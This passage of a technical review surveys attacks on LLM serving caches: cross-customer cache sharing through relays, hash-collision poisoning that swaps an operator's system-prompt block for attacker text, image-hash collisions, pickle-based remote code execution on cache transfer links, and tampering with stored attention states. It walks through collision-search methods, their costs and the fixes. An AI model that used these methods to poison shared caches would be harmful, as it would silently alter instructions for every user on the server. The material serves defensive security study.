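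These boundaries follow the provider's accounts, but several customers may share one account. Many customers reach models through relays, companies that resell access to several providers. Sun and colleagues tested five open-source relay programs, and none gave each customer a separate provider account by default. When two customers shared an account, all five let one read the other's cache state, with both OpenAI and Anthropic models.

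A study of 28 popular models on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, found cache reads between accounts for 12 of them, which carried about a third of the traffic in the sample. Results for eleven models were inconclusive, four models were not tested, and one showed no sharing on the route tested. In a comparison on one route, customers saw each other's cache in all five trials through OpenRouter's shared accounts and in none of five when they supplied their own provider accounts.

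Better configuration can't entirely solve this. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with more than 100 customers in one organisation must let some of them share a cache unless it adds its own value to separate them. Every later step must also preserve that value. In one test, a second relay overwrote the value set by the first, and two customers shared a cache again.

### What separation costs

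Gu and colleagues expected per-user caching to keep many of the benefits of sharing, because different users rarely send the same long beginning. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured reuse on three public data sets and found that it depends on the kind of traffic:

| Data set | Reuse within one user's requests | Reuse between users |
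|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT conversations | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Multi-turn chats | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| Prompts for many tasks | 0% | 63.1% |

Separating users would eliminate all of the reuse in the last row and less than a quarter of the reuse in the middle row. Chu and colleagues found that separating users lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

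Separating customers also uses memory. By the formula for cache size, a 2,000-token system prompt takes up 262 MB for Llama 3.1 8B. If 1,000 customers each have their own salt, the server needs up to 262 GB to keep a copy for each. vLLM's salt can't avoid this because it enters at the first block, so customers can't share even the public part of a prompt. Sun and colleagues calculated that separating customers only after the public instructions would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

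Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, extends SGLang to control whether each cached block can be shared between users. It marks every new block as private to its creator, checks the text in the background, and shares the block only if it passes. Simple patterns catch items such as e-mail addresses, a one-billion-parameter model is used to find less obvious personal details, and the main model classifies doubtful cases using the earlier conversation. SafeKV's throughput was up to 2.66 times that of fully separating users' caches, and in 94% of trials on average an attacker couldn't reliably tell from timing whether a sensitive text was cached.

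SafeKV also makes a shared block private again if its use looks suspicious, but the paper gives two conflicting triggers for this. One is a sudden rise in the ratio of different users to hits. The other is a persistently low ratio, which repeated guessing from a few accounts would produce. The later *CachePrune* (2026) also shares the parts of a prompt it classifies as harmless, and aims to do so at a finer grain.

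### What separation does for integrity

Salts were designed to stop timing leaks, but they also limit some attacks on the model's answers. A poisoned block does harm only if the victim's request reuses it. If the attacker and victim have different salts, the same text has different keys, so the server doesn't give the attacker's block to the victim. Separation also limits the damage from tampering with a single block. If 1,000 groups each have their own copy of a popular system prompt, a change to one copy affects one group instead of every user.

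Users who share a salt or an account remain exposed to one another. This was true of everyone who used Song and colleagues' summariser, even though DeepSeek kept its own customers apart. It is also true of staff whose company uses one OpenAI organisation for everyone, and it can be true of unrelated customers who use the same relay.

No form of separation checks the stored data, so even a salted key still matches after someone alters the block. Someone who can write to a shared cache store can therefore alter the blocks of every group in it. SafeKV checks whether a block is private and who created it, and its threat model explicitly excludes attackers with privileged access to the servers.

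Selective sharing also removes some of the protection that separation provides. The blocks that SafeKV shares with everyone include public instructions, which are the most valuable to alter because many users reuse them. SafeKV checks a block's text for private information, so a block with altered states would pass if its text contained none.

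## Hash collisions that return another prompt's cache, 2025–2026

Users who share a cache depend on the server to match each prompt to the right blocks. vLLM does this by computing a key from the text and returning the block stored under that key. If two different texts have the same key (a hash collision), the second one receives the states that the model computed for the first. An attacker can poison the cache this way with ordinary requests and no access to the cache itself. vLLM's developers fixed a flaw of this kind in February 2025. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) showed how few resources an attacker would have needed to exploit it.

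### How one prompt receives another's states

Collisions always exist in principle because there are more possible texts than keys. vLLM's keys were 64 bits long at the time, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different keys, while a 16-token block drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can have more than 10⁸² different contents. The cache is safe only if nobody can find two texts with the same key.

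A toy hash function shows how an attacker could find a collision. Suppose a server computes each block's key by adding the previous block's key to the block's token numbers and keeping the last two digits. The previous key is 10 and the operator's next block contains tokens 31, 5 and 22, so its key is 68. An attacker wants the model to read tokens 47 and 3 instead. Those two and the previous key add up to 60, so the attacker appends token 8 to reach 68. If the attacker's request arrives first, the server stores the states of 47, 3 and 8 under key 68. When a user later sends the operator's text, the server computes 68 and loads the attacker's block.

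In a chained hash, each block's key depends on the earlier text only through the previous block's key. One different token therefore normally changes every later key. But if two texts collide at one block and continue with the same tokens, all their later keys match too. Even if the attacker's text ends at the colliding block, the model computes the user's next blocks using the attacker's cached block, and the server stores the results under the keys for the user's text.

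The attacker does not control the whole answer, because the model still processes the user's question and must process at least the last token of any prompt to produce an answer. Wu and colleagues point out that the output therefore differs from what either the attacker's text or the user's would have produced. When the colliding block belongs to a system prompt, the model answers the user's question, but with the attacker's text in place of some of the operator's instructions.

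### Why fast hash functions are easy to collide

Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 are designed so that nobody can find a collision much faster than by trial and error. For a key of n bits, finding any two inputs with the same key takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts, because each new input could match any of the earlier ones. Finding an input that matches one particular key takes about 2ⁿ. SHA-256 keys have 256 bits, so finding even an arbitrary collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

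An attacker who wants to replace an operator's text has to match one particular key. With 64-bit keys and a billion attempts a second, trial and error would take almost 600 years. Python's built-in hash and other fast functions such as xxHash allow a quicker attack, because programmers designed them to spread entries evenly over a table with little computation and did not try to stop people from working backwards. Someone who knows the key they want can undo the function's steps, much as subtraction was enough in the toy example.

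### Python 3.12 and vLLM's predictable keys

To stop attackers from overloading servers with colliding inputs, Python's developers added an option in version 3.2.3 that mixes a random number into the hashes of text strings each time Python starts. They turned it on by default in version 3.3. The protection does not cover tokens, because they are whole numbers.

The first block of a prompt has no predecessor, so vLLM used Python's empty value, None, in place of the previous block's key. Up to Python 3.11, hash(None) depended on None's memory address, which the operating system normally changes each time a program starts. This accidentally made vLLM's keys unpredictable. Python 3.12 made hash(None) a constant so that programs would be easier to reproduce. A given text then had the same key on every vLLM server that ran the new Python version, and an attacker could search for collisions on their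 own computer.

The flaw is CVE-2025-25183. According to vLLM's advisory of 6 February, as copied in OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), version 0.7.2 starts the chain from a value that changes each time vLLM runs. The developers wrote that a function such as SHA-256 would protect best, but they did not adopt one then because it would use more time and memory. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, lists no workaround in *CVE-2025-25183 Detail* and advises all users to upgrade.

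The advisory also estimates how often collisions happen by chance. Assuming evenly distributed keys, a cache of 50,000 messages and an average prompt length of 300, presumably in tokens, it gives a rate of about one collision per trillion requests. Each prompt fills almost 19 blocks, so the cache holds about 940,000 keys. A new request brings 19 more, which makes some 18 million pairs that could match, and 2⁶⁴ divided by 18 million is about a trillion, which matches the advisory's figure. A server that handles 100 requests a second would see one collision in roughly 300 years.

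The estimate suggests that accidental collisions are unlikely, but it is little help in judging the risk of an attack, because the flaw let attackers calculate a collision instead of relying on chance.

### Which serving programs were affected

Wu and colleagues examined ten open-source programs that cache text, images or answers. Seven run models and reuse attention states, and five of those looked up text in a way that allowed collisions. The table also shows how the developers responded to the flaw.

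| Program | Lookup of text | Collisions possible | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Random start value in 0.7.2; SHA-256 by default since 0.11 |
| AIBrix (ByteDance) | xxHash | Yes | Random seed; flaw fixed in 0.3.0 |
| LMDeploy (Shanghai AI Lab) | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Developers confirmed the flaw |
| rtp-llm (Alibaba) | Jenkins hash | Yes | Developers confirmed the flaw |
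| Text Generation Inference (Hugging Face) | xxHash | Yes | None reported |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | Hash similar to FNV | No | None needed for text |
| SGLang | Compares tokens in a radix tree | No | None needed for text |

FNV, Jenkins and xxHash are fast, non-cryptographic hash functions. TensorRT-LLM's entry shows that using such a function doesn't always lead to wrong matches, because a program can check more than the key before it reuses a block.

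AIBrix, which manages groups of vLLM servers, has its own vulnerability record, CVE-2025-1953. The report behind it, kexinoh's *Vllm aibrix 0.2.0 prefix cache reuse* (2025), found that AIBrix used xxHash with a fixed seed, so anyone could predict its keys. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1953* (2025) rates the severity 2.6 out of 10 and lists the affected file as part of a gateway, which receives requests and passes them to servers. If the gateway uses these keys only to choose a server, a collision would send a request to the wrong machine without returning wrong states. The record may therefore describe a weaker problem than the one in vLLM.

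### Four rules for a safe cache key

From their survey, Wu and colleagues derived four rules. They describe the making of a key in one line:

key = H(S(input, metadata), namespace)

S serialises the input, turning it into a sequence of bytes, and H is the hash function. The metadata are facts about the input, such as an image's width and height, and the namespace identifies the user or group.

Serialisation soundness requires that two inputs become the same bytes only if they are equivalent. Namespace separation requires different keys for different users or groups, which vLLM's cache salt provides if the operator sets it. Collision-resistant hashing requires that different bytes give different keys, except with negligible probability. Safe retrieval requires the server to return an entry only if the match satisfies the other rules.

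The built-in hash violated the collision-resistance rule. Wu and colleagues also count it as a breach of serialisation soundness when a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, maps several rare characters to the same "unknown" token. This seems harmless for attention states, because the model reads only the tokens and would compute the same states for texts that differ only in those characters.

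None of the four rules protects against changes to a block that is already stored.

### Replacing part of a system prompt

To measure the resources an attack requires, Wu and colleagues ran vLLM 0.6.4 under Python 3.12 on their own machine, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They used the structure of the system prompt that xAI had published for its chatbot Grok 3. Tokens 912 to 928 of that prompt, exactly one block, contained the current date.

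The researchers wrote a false instruction of 12 tokens about a software package, then searched for four more tokens that would give the full block the same key as the genuine one. Four tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 allow about 5 × 10²⁰ combinations, more than the number of 64-bit keys, so a suitable set almost always exists. Trying them one by one would take centuries. Because the function's steps are reversible, the researchers could compute one list of values forwards from the beginning of the block and another backwards from the desired key, then look for a value that appeared in both. This took about 30 minutes on two ordinary processor cores with 128 GB of memory and cost about $0.05 at Amazon's cloud prices.

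The server then reused the planted block in every trial, and the false instruction changed the model's later answers. The experiment shows that the method works, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed against a busy service. The researchers avoided testing live systems for ethical reasons. The choice of prompt doesn't mean that Grok itself was exposed, since their survey lists xAI as a user of SGLang, which compares the tokens of a text directly.

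Wu and colleagues also used collisions to get unwanted content past moderation systems built on language models.

### A low score for a cheap attack

CVE-2025-25183 has a severity score of 2.6 out of 10, which counts as low. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-25183* lists the ratings behind the score. An attacker can act over the network with only basic access, but the attack is highly complex and requires some action by a user. It has a low effect on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability.

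The computation is trivial, but practical obstacles support the complexity rating. The attacker must know the exact text of the prompt up to and including the block to be replaced, because every earlier token affects the key. Some companies publish their system prompts, as xAI did, and PromptPeek recovered prompts from timing in laboratory tests. The tokenizer is usually public too. A private prompt containing a user's own data is a much harder target.

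The attacker must also store the colliding block before the genuine one is cached. Otherwise, the colliding request reuses the genuine block, and the server stores nothing new. Blocks of a popular system prompt rarely leave the cache, so the attacker has to wait until the prompt changes or the cache is empty, for instance after a restart. Wu and colleagues found that Grok and the chat services of OpenAI, Kimi and Qwen include the date in their system prompts, so the block with the date and all the blocks after it get new keys every day. An attacker who stored a colliding block just before the first genuine request of the day could, for up to 24 hours, affect everyone who shared the cache.

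Large services run many servers, and unless these share a pool of caches, one planted block would affect only the users whose requests reach the same server. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that limits on requests per customer also make the attack harder.

The low rating for integrity is less convincing because the harm depends on how many people share the server. A wrong block on a private server with one user spoils one person's answers, but on a public chatbot it could change the operator's instructions for everybody. Users would have no way to notice, because the prompt itself stays intact. Operators of shared services had reason to treat the flaw as more serious than the score of 2.6 suggests.

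### Different images with the same key

A prompt represents an image with placeholder tokens that are the same for every image. vLLM therefore adds a hash of the image to the key of each block that contains these tokens. When two prompts have the same text but different images, only this hash distinguishes their keys.

According to Debian's *CVE-2025-46722*, vLLM hashed only the raw bytes of an image's pixels and left out its width, height and colour mode. An image of 30 by 100 pixels and one of 100 by 30 can have the same bytes in the same order, and so the same hash, although they look different. Wu and colleagues give another example, with images that store colours as numbers pointing to a palette. Changing only the palette changes the picture but not the hash.

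vLLM already hashed images with BLAKE3, a cryptographic function, but it could give the function the same bytes for two different pictures, so a stronger hash function would not have helped. An attacker could make such a pair with almost no effort. Debian lists versions from 0.7.0 as affected and 0.9.0 as the first fixed version. Wu and colleagues report testing 0.6.4, so the official range may begin too late.

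Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* rates this flaw at 4.2. It rates the effect on integrity as "none" and the effects on confidentiality and availability as low, which is hard to reconcile with its description of an attacker who poisons the cache and causes unexpected output. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw and judged that attackers could not automate it, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-46722*.

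SGLang had a different weakness with images. It computed a SHA-256 hash but kept only 30 bits, so that the result would fit in place of a token. Matching a particular image therefore takes about a billion attempts, and finding any two images that match takes only about 33,000. The radix tree could not detect a false match because it compares tokens, and the shortened hash was the token. SGLang's developers later kept 64 bits, but finding any matching pair still takes only about four billion attempts. Wu and colleagues produced one by changing the last few pixels of an image. For images already in accelerator memory, SGLang used a simplified xxHash that an attacker can reverse. Its developers have acknowledged the flaws.

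### Random seeds, canonical serialisation and SHA-256

A random start value adds no computing time and prevents attackers from preparing collisions in advance. Wu and colleagues estimated that an attacker would then have to send 2⁴⁰ messages, or about 1.1 trillion, to find a collision in a cache holding 50,000 messages of 400 tokens. This would cost about $88 million for a 7-billion-parameter model. Their formula gives about 590 billion messages, so the cost would be nearer to $47 million. The collision could be with any of the 1.25 million stored blocks, so it is unlikely to be with the one the attacker wants. The estimate assumes that the attacker can only guess. A weakness in the hash function that worked for every start value would make the attack much cheaper.

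If each server uses its own random value, the same text gets different keys on different machines, so they can't share cached blocks by key. In the AIBrix report, kexinoh therefore proposed one secret seed for the whole cluster. This defence depends on keeping the seed secret. In LMCache's example of a shared cache, operators set Python's hash seed to 0 on every process so that the keys agree. That value is public, so with a fast hash function the keys would be predictable again.

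The fix for image collisions is canonical serialisation, which means converting every input to one standard form before hashing it. vLLM now converts images to a common colour format and includes their dimensions in the hashed data, along with the shapes of videos and other arrays. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM also adopted this method.

SHA-256 removes the need for secrecy because an attacker who knows everything about the key still can't find a collision. Contributors to vLLM measured how long it takes in March 2025, in a forum thread called *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*. They hashed 50,000 tokens in 3,125 blocks on two processors. SHA-256 works on bytes, so the program first has to serialise the tokens, and the format affected the time considerably.

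| Method | Apple M2 | Intel Xeon, 2.2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Python's built-in hash | 0.68 ms | 1.53 ms |
| SHA-256 with Python's pickle format | 3.58 ms | 7.78 ms |
| SHA-256 with JSON | 8.85 ms | 20.79 ms |

With the pickle format, SHA-256 took about five times as long as the built-in hash. Wu and colleagues put the ratio at ten, but either way the extra time is only a few milliseconds. vLLM's documentation for the first versions with SHA-256 gave about 6 ms for 50,000 tokens. At Song and colleagues' estimate of 45 microseconds per token, computing the states for a prompt of that length would take more than two seconds, so hashing would add about 0.3%. The share is larger when the whole prompt is already cached, because loading the states would take only about 17 ms by Song and colleagues' figures, and an extra 6 ms of hashing would be noticeable. These figures come from different machines,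 so they give only the order of magnitude.

Larger blocks reduce the overhead because the server computes fewer keys. Wu and colleagues note that DeepSeek uses blocks of 64 tokens and OpenAI uses blocks of 1,024, while vLLM uses 16. But larger blocks also make the server recompute more text where two prompts diverge.

### Which hash functions servers use now

vLLM added SHA-256 as an option in version 0.8.3, and vLLM's documentation advised operators with several tenants to turn it on. It became the default in version 0.11, according to vLLM's current documentation. The documentation for version 0.12 still described the built-in hash as the default, but this was probably an oversight. By version 0.11.1, vLLM's code accepted only two choices, both based on SHA-256. They differ in serialisation. The default uses pickle, whose output can change between versions of Python, while the alternative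 uses CBOR, a standard binary format that gives the same keys in any programming language.

vLLM operators can again choose faster hash functions, including a 128-bit xxHash, though the documentation warns that xxHash could cause undefined behaviour or leak private data between tenants. A recent release also made the start value the same on every server by default, so that machines can share caches without extra configuration. This does not help an attacker find collisions in SHA-256. But an operator who switches to xxHash on such a release has neither a cryptographic function nor an unpredictable start value, and the lack of both led to the 2025 flaw. Collisions would be harder to find with 128-bit keys than they were with 64-bit keys, but xxHash was not designed to resist attackers searching for them.

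Other serving programs have been slower than vLLM to fix the problem. AIBrix relies on a random seed. LMDeploy, rtp-llm and SGLang had confirmed the problem when Wu and colleagues published their paper, but the paper reported no fixes from them. The 2026 documentation of xLLM, another serving program, describes a prefix cache based on MurmurHash, a fast non-cryptographic hash function. Whether an attacker could exploit that cache also depends on details such as the seed and any further comparison of tokens.

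Programs that keep a fast hash could also guard against collisions by storing each block's tokens next to its states and comparing them with the prompt's tokens when the keys match. At four bytes per token, the tokens of a 16-token block take up 64 bytes, while its states take up 2 MiB for Llama 3.1 8B. The server would have to compare every block from the start of the prompt and confirm that each was computed as a continuation of the one before it.

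## Transfer links and cache stores without authentication, 2025–2026

Comparing the tokens as well as the keys would prevent collisions, but it would not stop someone who can write to the memory or storage that holds the cache. While the cache stays in one accelerator's memory, writing to it requires control of the server or its hardware. Once it is sent to another machine or a shared store, more machines, programs and people can reach it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and developers disclosed flaws in several serving programs that did not check who was sending data over their internal connections.

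### How a cache reaches another machine

Disaggregated servers often exchange caches by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) describes RDMA as transferring more than 100 gigabits a second with microsecond delays, and notes that it "lacks built-in encryption".

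Many serving programs can leave the transfer to NIXL, an open-source library from Nvidia that works with vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, LMCache and Dynamo. Nvidia's introduction to the library describes a transfer in four steps:

1. Each server starts an agent, a program that manages transfers, and registers the areas of memory that may hold caches. Registration creates access keys, and only a process with the right key can read or write that memory.
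2. The agent combines the keys and its connection details in a metadata record. A controlling process passes this record to the other server, either directly or through a shared directory such as etcd.
3. One server requests a read or a write, giving the locations on both machines, and the data moves.
4. That server checks when the transfer has finished and usually notifies the other one.

An access key works like a shared password. Anyone who has it can access the memory, and it provides no check that the data is correct. Nvidia advises developers to register large areas of memory, because registration is slow and a transfer can then go anywhere within the area, so a leaked key could expose far more than one request's cache.

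Serving programs differ in which server transfers the cache. According to Nvidia's *SGLang Disaggregated Serving*, SGLang's decode servers give the prefill servers the addresses of their accelerator memory once, when they connect. For each request, the decode server sets aside space, the prefill server writes the cache directly into it, and the decode server keeps checking whether the transfer is complete. Nvidia's *Disaggregated Serving* explains that with vLLM under Dynamo, the prefill server first finishes its work and returns block numbers and connection details. A router adds these to the request and sends it to a decode server, which uses them to obtain the cache. For large caches, Nvidia's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide* recommends that the receiver read the data rather than the sender write it.

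Whether prefill servers write the cache to decode servers or decode servers read it from prefill servers affects which machines have to be trusted. If prefill servers write, each needs access to the memory of the decode servers it works with. If decode servers read, they can keep their own memory closed, but they still accept whatever is at the address they were given. An attacker could change the states on the prefill server or change the address on its way to the decode server.

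The directory of addresses is also sensitive. Nvidia's *Dynamo Disaggregation* describes a design in which each server stores the descriptors of all its cache blocks in etcd. Prefill servers load these descriptors and can then read and write the blocks without involving the other server's engine. An attacker who could read this directory and reach the RDMA network would have much of what they needed to overwrite a block, and one who could change the directory might redirect transfers.

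### Why these links often lack protection

RDMA's design includes some safeguards against errors but few against an attacker inside the network. RoCEv2, the version that runs over ordinary Ethernet, adds checksums to each packet, but like TCP's, these catch only accidental damage. *NeVerMore* (2022), a study of storage systems that use RDMA, found that RDMA's connection setup software sends all connection parameters in plain text. A program without special privileges could forge messages that made two machines treat their connection as ended. This attack interrupts a transfer without altering it, but it shows that the security of these connections depends on trusting everyone inside the network.

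Operators could instead send caches over an encrypted TCP connection, but TCP's low speed is an obstacle. According to Nvidia's communication guide, production deployments require RDMA. In a measurement on Amazon's cloud, the wait for the first token was about 98 seconds over TCP, against an expected 0.2 to 0.5 seconds with RDMA. That test probably exaggerates the penalty, because TCP moved only about 100 megabytes a second, and the expected range in Nvidia's guide is 1,000 to 3,000. Even at those higher speeds, transferring the cache for an 8,000-token prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, about a gigabyte, would take a third of a second to a second.

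The cache may also pass through main memory on the way. According to *SAC* (2026), a paper on memory pools for serving, Mooncake and LMCache copy it from the accelerator to a buffer in main memory before sending it to the remote pool. Luo and colleagues also moved caches to main memory before sending them, because accelerators on cheap cloud machines have little memory, and noted that the copies can be reused for later requests. Software that can write to main memory could therefore alter a cache without access to the accelerator or the network.

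*Prefill-as-a-Service* uses RDMA only inside each cluster and connects clusters in different data centres by dedicated lines or VPC peering, which joins two private networks in a cloud. With these links, the operator also relies on whoever runs the line or the cloud network.

### Stores that return any matching entry

A block in a store is easier to alter than a block in transit because it stays in one place until the system removes it. NIXL can work with files, solid-state drives and cloud storage such as Amazon S3 and Azure Blob. For a remote store, it uses the storage system's client program on the serving machine. That machine needs write permission to save blocks and read permission to reuse them, and one machine commonly does both. If all servers share the same credentials, an attacker who obtains them from one server can change every entry. Storage administrators may also be able to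 change every entry, without running a serving program.

Restricting write access can show that an authorised account stored a block, but not that the model computed it. The server loading the block would have to check that. The best evidence on whether servers do so comes from a study of accidental mix-ups, *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers read the source code of three connectors that link vLLM to shared stores: LMCache's, vLLM's own file-based store and its Mooncake integration. They then ran experiments with LMCache, the file-based store and HiCache, SGLang's shared store, on 12 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

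All three vLLM connectors build their lookup keys from the tokens and a few general details. LMCache, for example, adds the model's name, the number of accelerators the model is split across, the worker's position among them and the number format. None includes the adapter, the version of the model's parameters or the precision at which the server stores them. A request for one adapter can therefore receive states computed with another, although vLLM's local cache keeps them separate.

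To confirm this, the researchers processed a prompt on one accelerator, then sent it to another with a different configuration. They checked whether the second server loaded tokens from the store and compared its output with that of a server with the store turned off. With the wrong adapter's states, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.64, and the server reported no error. In SGLang, states stored in an incompatible number format reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks from 0.94 to zero. States from a model held at a different precision changed the output but did not significantly reduce accuracy.

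Without being attacked, these servers accepted cached states that were wrong for their configuration, which strongly suggests that they would also accept deliberately altered ones. In April 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura wrote that they knew of no earlier proposal to check cached states while a server runs. The vLLM experiments used version 0.9.2, so later releases may behave differently.

The study also found that vLLM applies its cache salt only to the local cache and doesn't pass it to any of the three connectors, so customers with different salts share entries in the store. In a test, an attacker on another server who didn't know the victim's salt used timing to identify the victim's prompt from a list of candidates with 93% accuracy. The missing salt also weakens integrity, because a single altered entry in the store can reach customers in every salt group.

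The file-based store looks up entries by an MD5 hash of the tokens. Cryptographers consider MD5 broken because they can easily construct two inputs with the same hash, although finding another input that matches a particular one is still impractical. The hash does little to stop someone with write access, because anyone who knows a public system prompt and the connector's method can work out which entry holds the prompt's states.

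Operators following one deployment guide had to change the store's namespace by hand whenever they changed the parameters, precision or adapters. Song, Cao and colleagues added the missing information, including the salt, to the keys in vLLM and SGLang, which changed the time to load a cached prompt by at most 0.34 milliseconds. This prevents accidental mix-ups and restores the separation between customers, but it does not protect the stored numbers.

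### Flaws in vLLM's transfer software

In the spring of 2025, vLLM's developers published three advisories about flaws in the software that moves caches between machines. All three involved pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Pickled data can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading it, so anyone who can send pickled data to a program that loads it can run code on that program's machine.

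The first, CVE-2025-29783, was in vLLM's integration with Mooncake. The function that received cached states passed raw bytes from the network to pickle. According to the project's advisory, copied in OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025), there appeared to be no authentication or network control to stop arbitrary users from sending such bytes. The advisory of 19 March rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10, assuming the attacker was on a neighbouring network and had some basic access. Version 0.8.0 fixed it.

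Six weeks later, the developers disclosed a similar flaw in the same integration, CVE-2025-32444. Another part of the code unpickled data as a side effect of receiving a message. OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) gives this one the maximum severity score of 10.0. The software listened on all the machine's network interfaces, including any that faced a public network, and an attacker needed no access rights. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw. Servers that did not use Mooncake had neither flaw.

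The third flaw, CVE-2025-47277, was in PyNcclPipe, a service that sends caches directly between accelerators and passes control messages through the machines' processors. Operators could set a private network address for it, but NVD's *CVE-2025-47277 Detail* explains that vLLM used this address only when connecting to the service. PyTorch's TCPStore, which listened for connections, accepted them on every network interface. An operator who followed the instructions could therefore still have left the service open to other networks.

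According to the project's advisory, copied in GCVE's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2025), the problem affects only vLLM's older V0 engine. vLLM's developers privately reported the listening behaviour to PyTorch, whose developers judged it intentional, according to GitLab's advisory database. Since vLLM version 0.8.5, the PyNcclPipe service has listened only on the private address, but other machines on that private network can still reach it.

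### The same mistake in other serving programs

Similar flaws appeared in other serving programs in 2026. LightLLM can run prefill and decode on separate machines under a coordinating server. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-26220 Detail*, this server accepted binary messages without authentication and passed them directly to pickle. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220* rates the flaw 9.3.

LMDeploy, which had also allowed hash collisions, received messages about freeing cache space on other servers. It checked their type only after pickle had loaded them and run any code inside. According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, whoever asked the server to connect also chose the address it received these messages from. Lutra Security's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026) dates the vulnerability record to 19 August.

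| Flaw | Software | Severity | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-29783 | vLLM with Mooncake | 9.0 | 0.6.5 to 0.7.3 |
| CVE-2025-32444 | vLLM with Mooncake | 10.0 | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 |
| CVE-2025-47277 | vLLM with PyNcclPipe | 9.8 | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 |
| CVE-2026-26220 | LightLLM, prefill and decode on separate machines | 9.3 | 1.1.0 and earlier |
| CVE-2026-76850 | LMDeploy, prefill and decode on separate machines | 9.3 | 0.9.2 up to, but not including, 0.16.0 |

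The last two scores use a newer version of the rating system, so they are not exactly comparable with the others. SGLang had a related flaw, CVE-2026-14890, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) rates 9.1. It was in a backup feature for models spread over several accelerators and did not involve the cache, but it also combined an open network socket with pickle.

These scores are far above the 2.6 that vLLM's hash collision received because they rate the ability to run code, not to alter caches. Replacing pickle with a format that can hold only numbers removes the danger of code execution, but the receiver still doesn't know who sent the numbers. Without authentication, an attacker on the same link could supply false states.

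### What the security guidance asks of operators

vLLM's developers leave the protection of these links to the network. vLLM's *Security* page calls all communication between machines "insecure by default", names cache transfers among the examples and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. It also repeats PyTorch's warning that its own communication features send messages unencrypted and accept connections "from anywhere without checks". Operators should block all incoming connections except those to the port that handles users' requests, and let only trusted machines reach the ports for cache transfers. The documentation for version 0.8.5, the release that fixed two of the flaws, already gave the same advice about isolation in vLLM's *Security Guide*.

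Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* rates the PyNcclPipe flaw as moderate, with a score of 7.5, while the official record gives 9.8. Red Hat argues that its products restrict vLLM machines to an isolated network by default and that few installations use the affected configuration. The official score assumes that an attacker can reach the service from any network. Neither score is based on a count of exposed servers, so the gap reflects different assumptions about how carefully operators configure their networks.

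An isolated network keeps outsiders out, but the machines inside it still trust one another, so an attacker who takes over one can reach the internal ports of the rest. Nvidia's example settings for InfiniBand, a fast network often used for RDMA, run the serving program as administrator within its container and give it extra permissions to lock memory in place. These settings make RDMA work, but they also give more power to anyone who exploits a flaw in the program.

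### Would an attacker with code execution bother with the cache?

An attacker who can run code on a server can rewrite answers before they reach users, replace the model or read everyone's prompts, all of which are simpler than editing a cache. This applies to the five flaws in the table wherever the attacker gains control of the machine that produces the answers. The flaws show that internal links accepted data from unauthenticated senders, but not that anyone had a reason to tamper with cached states.

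The objection is weaker when the attacker controls less. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* assumes an attacker who can read and write cached states in storage or in transit but can't change the prompt or the model's parameters. Someone with a stolen storage account is in roughly this position, since they can't run anything on the serving machines and can only influence an answer by changing the stored states. A changed block also keeps affecting new requests until the system removes it.

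An attacker on a transfer link has less time than one with access to a cache store, because the cached states pass in a fraction of a second. They must also alter the data without causing an error. They might instead target the model's parameters, which NIXL can also carry between machines. Altered parameters would affect every later answer, but servers load parameters only occasionally, for instance at startup or after an update, while caches cross the link with each request.

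An attacker who can run code on a compromised prefill server still does not control the answer, because the decode server produces the text. In vLLM, the decode server also recalculates the first token, so the prefill server affects the answer mainly through the cache. If the prefill server also saves blocks to a shared pool, altered states can reach decode servers that never communicated with it, and they may remain in the pool after the operator has repaired the compromised machine. The operator would therefore also have to empty the pool, or at least remove every block that the machine had written.

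### Known incidents

The public vulnerability records report no exploitation of the vLLM flaws. An assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) found none, but it is dated 30 April 2025, one day after the advisory. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) shows that the PyNcclPipe flaw was not on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, and lists an estimated probability of exploitation below 1%. Both entries cover any attack through these flaws, not only cache tampering. The tampering studies by Hossain and colleagues and in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* are experiments, not investigations of attacks on a working service.

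The absence of reports is weak evidence that no tampering has happened, because a server that does not check stored states cannot record that it loaded an altered one. The operator would see only a strange answer, which language models also produce without any attack.

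## Overwriting cached states to redirect generation, late 2025

An attacker could gain write access to a cache through, for instance, an unauthenticated transfer link or a stolen storage account. The attacker could then degrade the model's output, making answers wrong or unreadable, or direct it, making the model produce chosen content. Almost any large change to the stored numbers degrades an answer, but directing one requires numbers that represent particular content. In late 2025, researchers published an experiment of each kind.

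### Degrading answers by damaging keys

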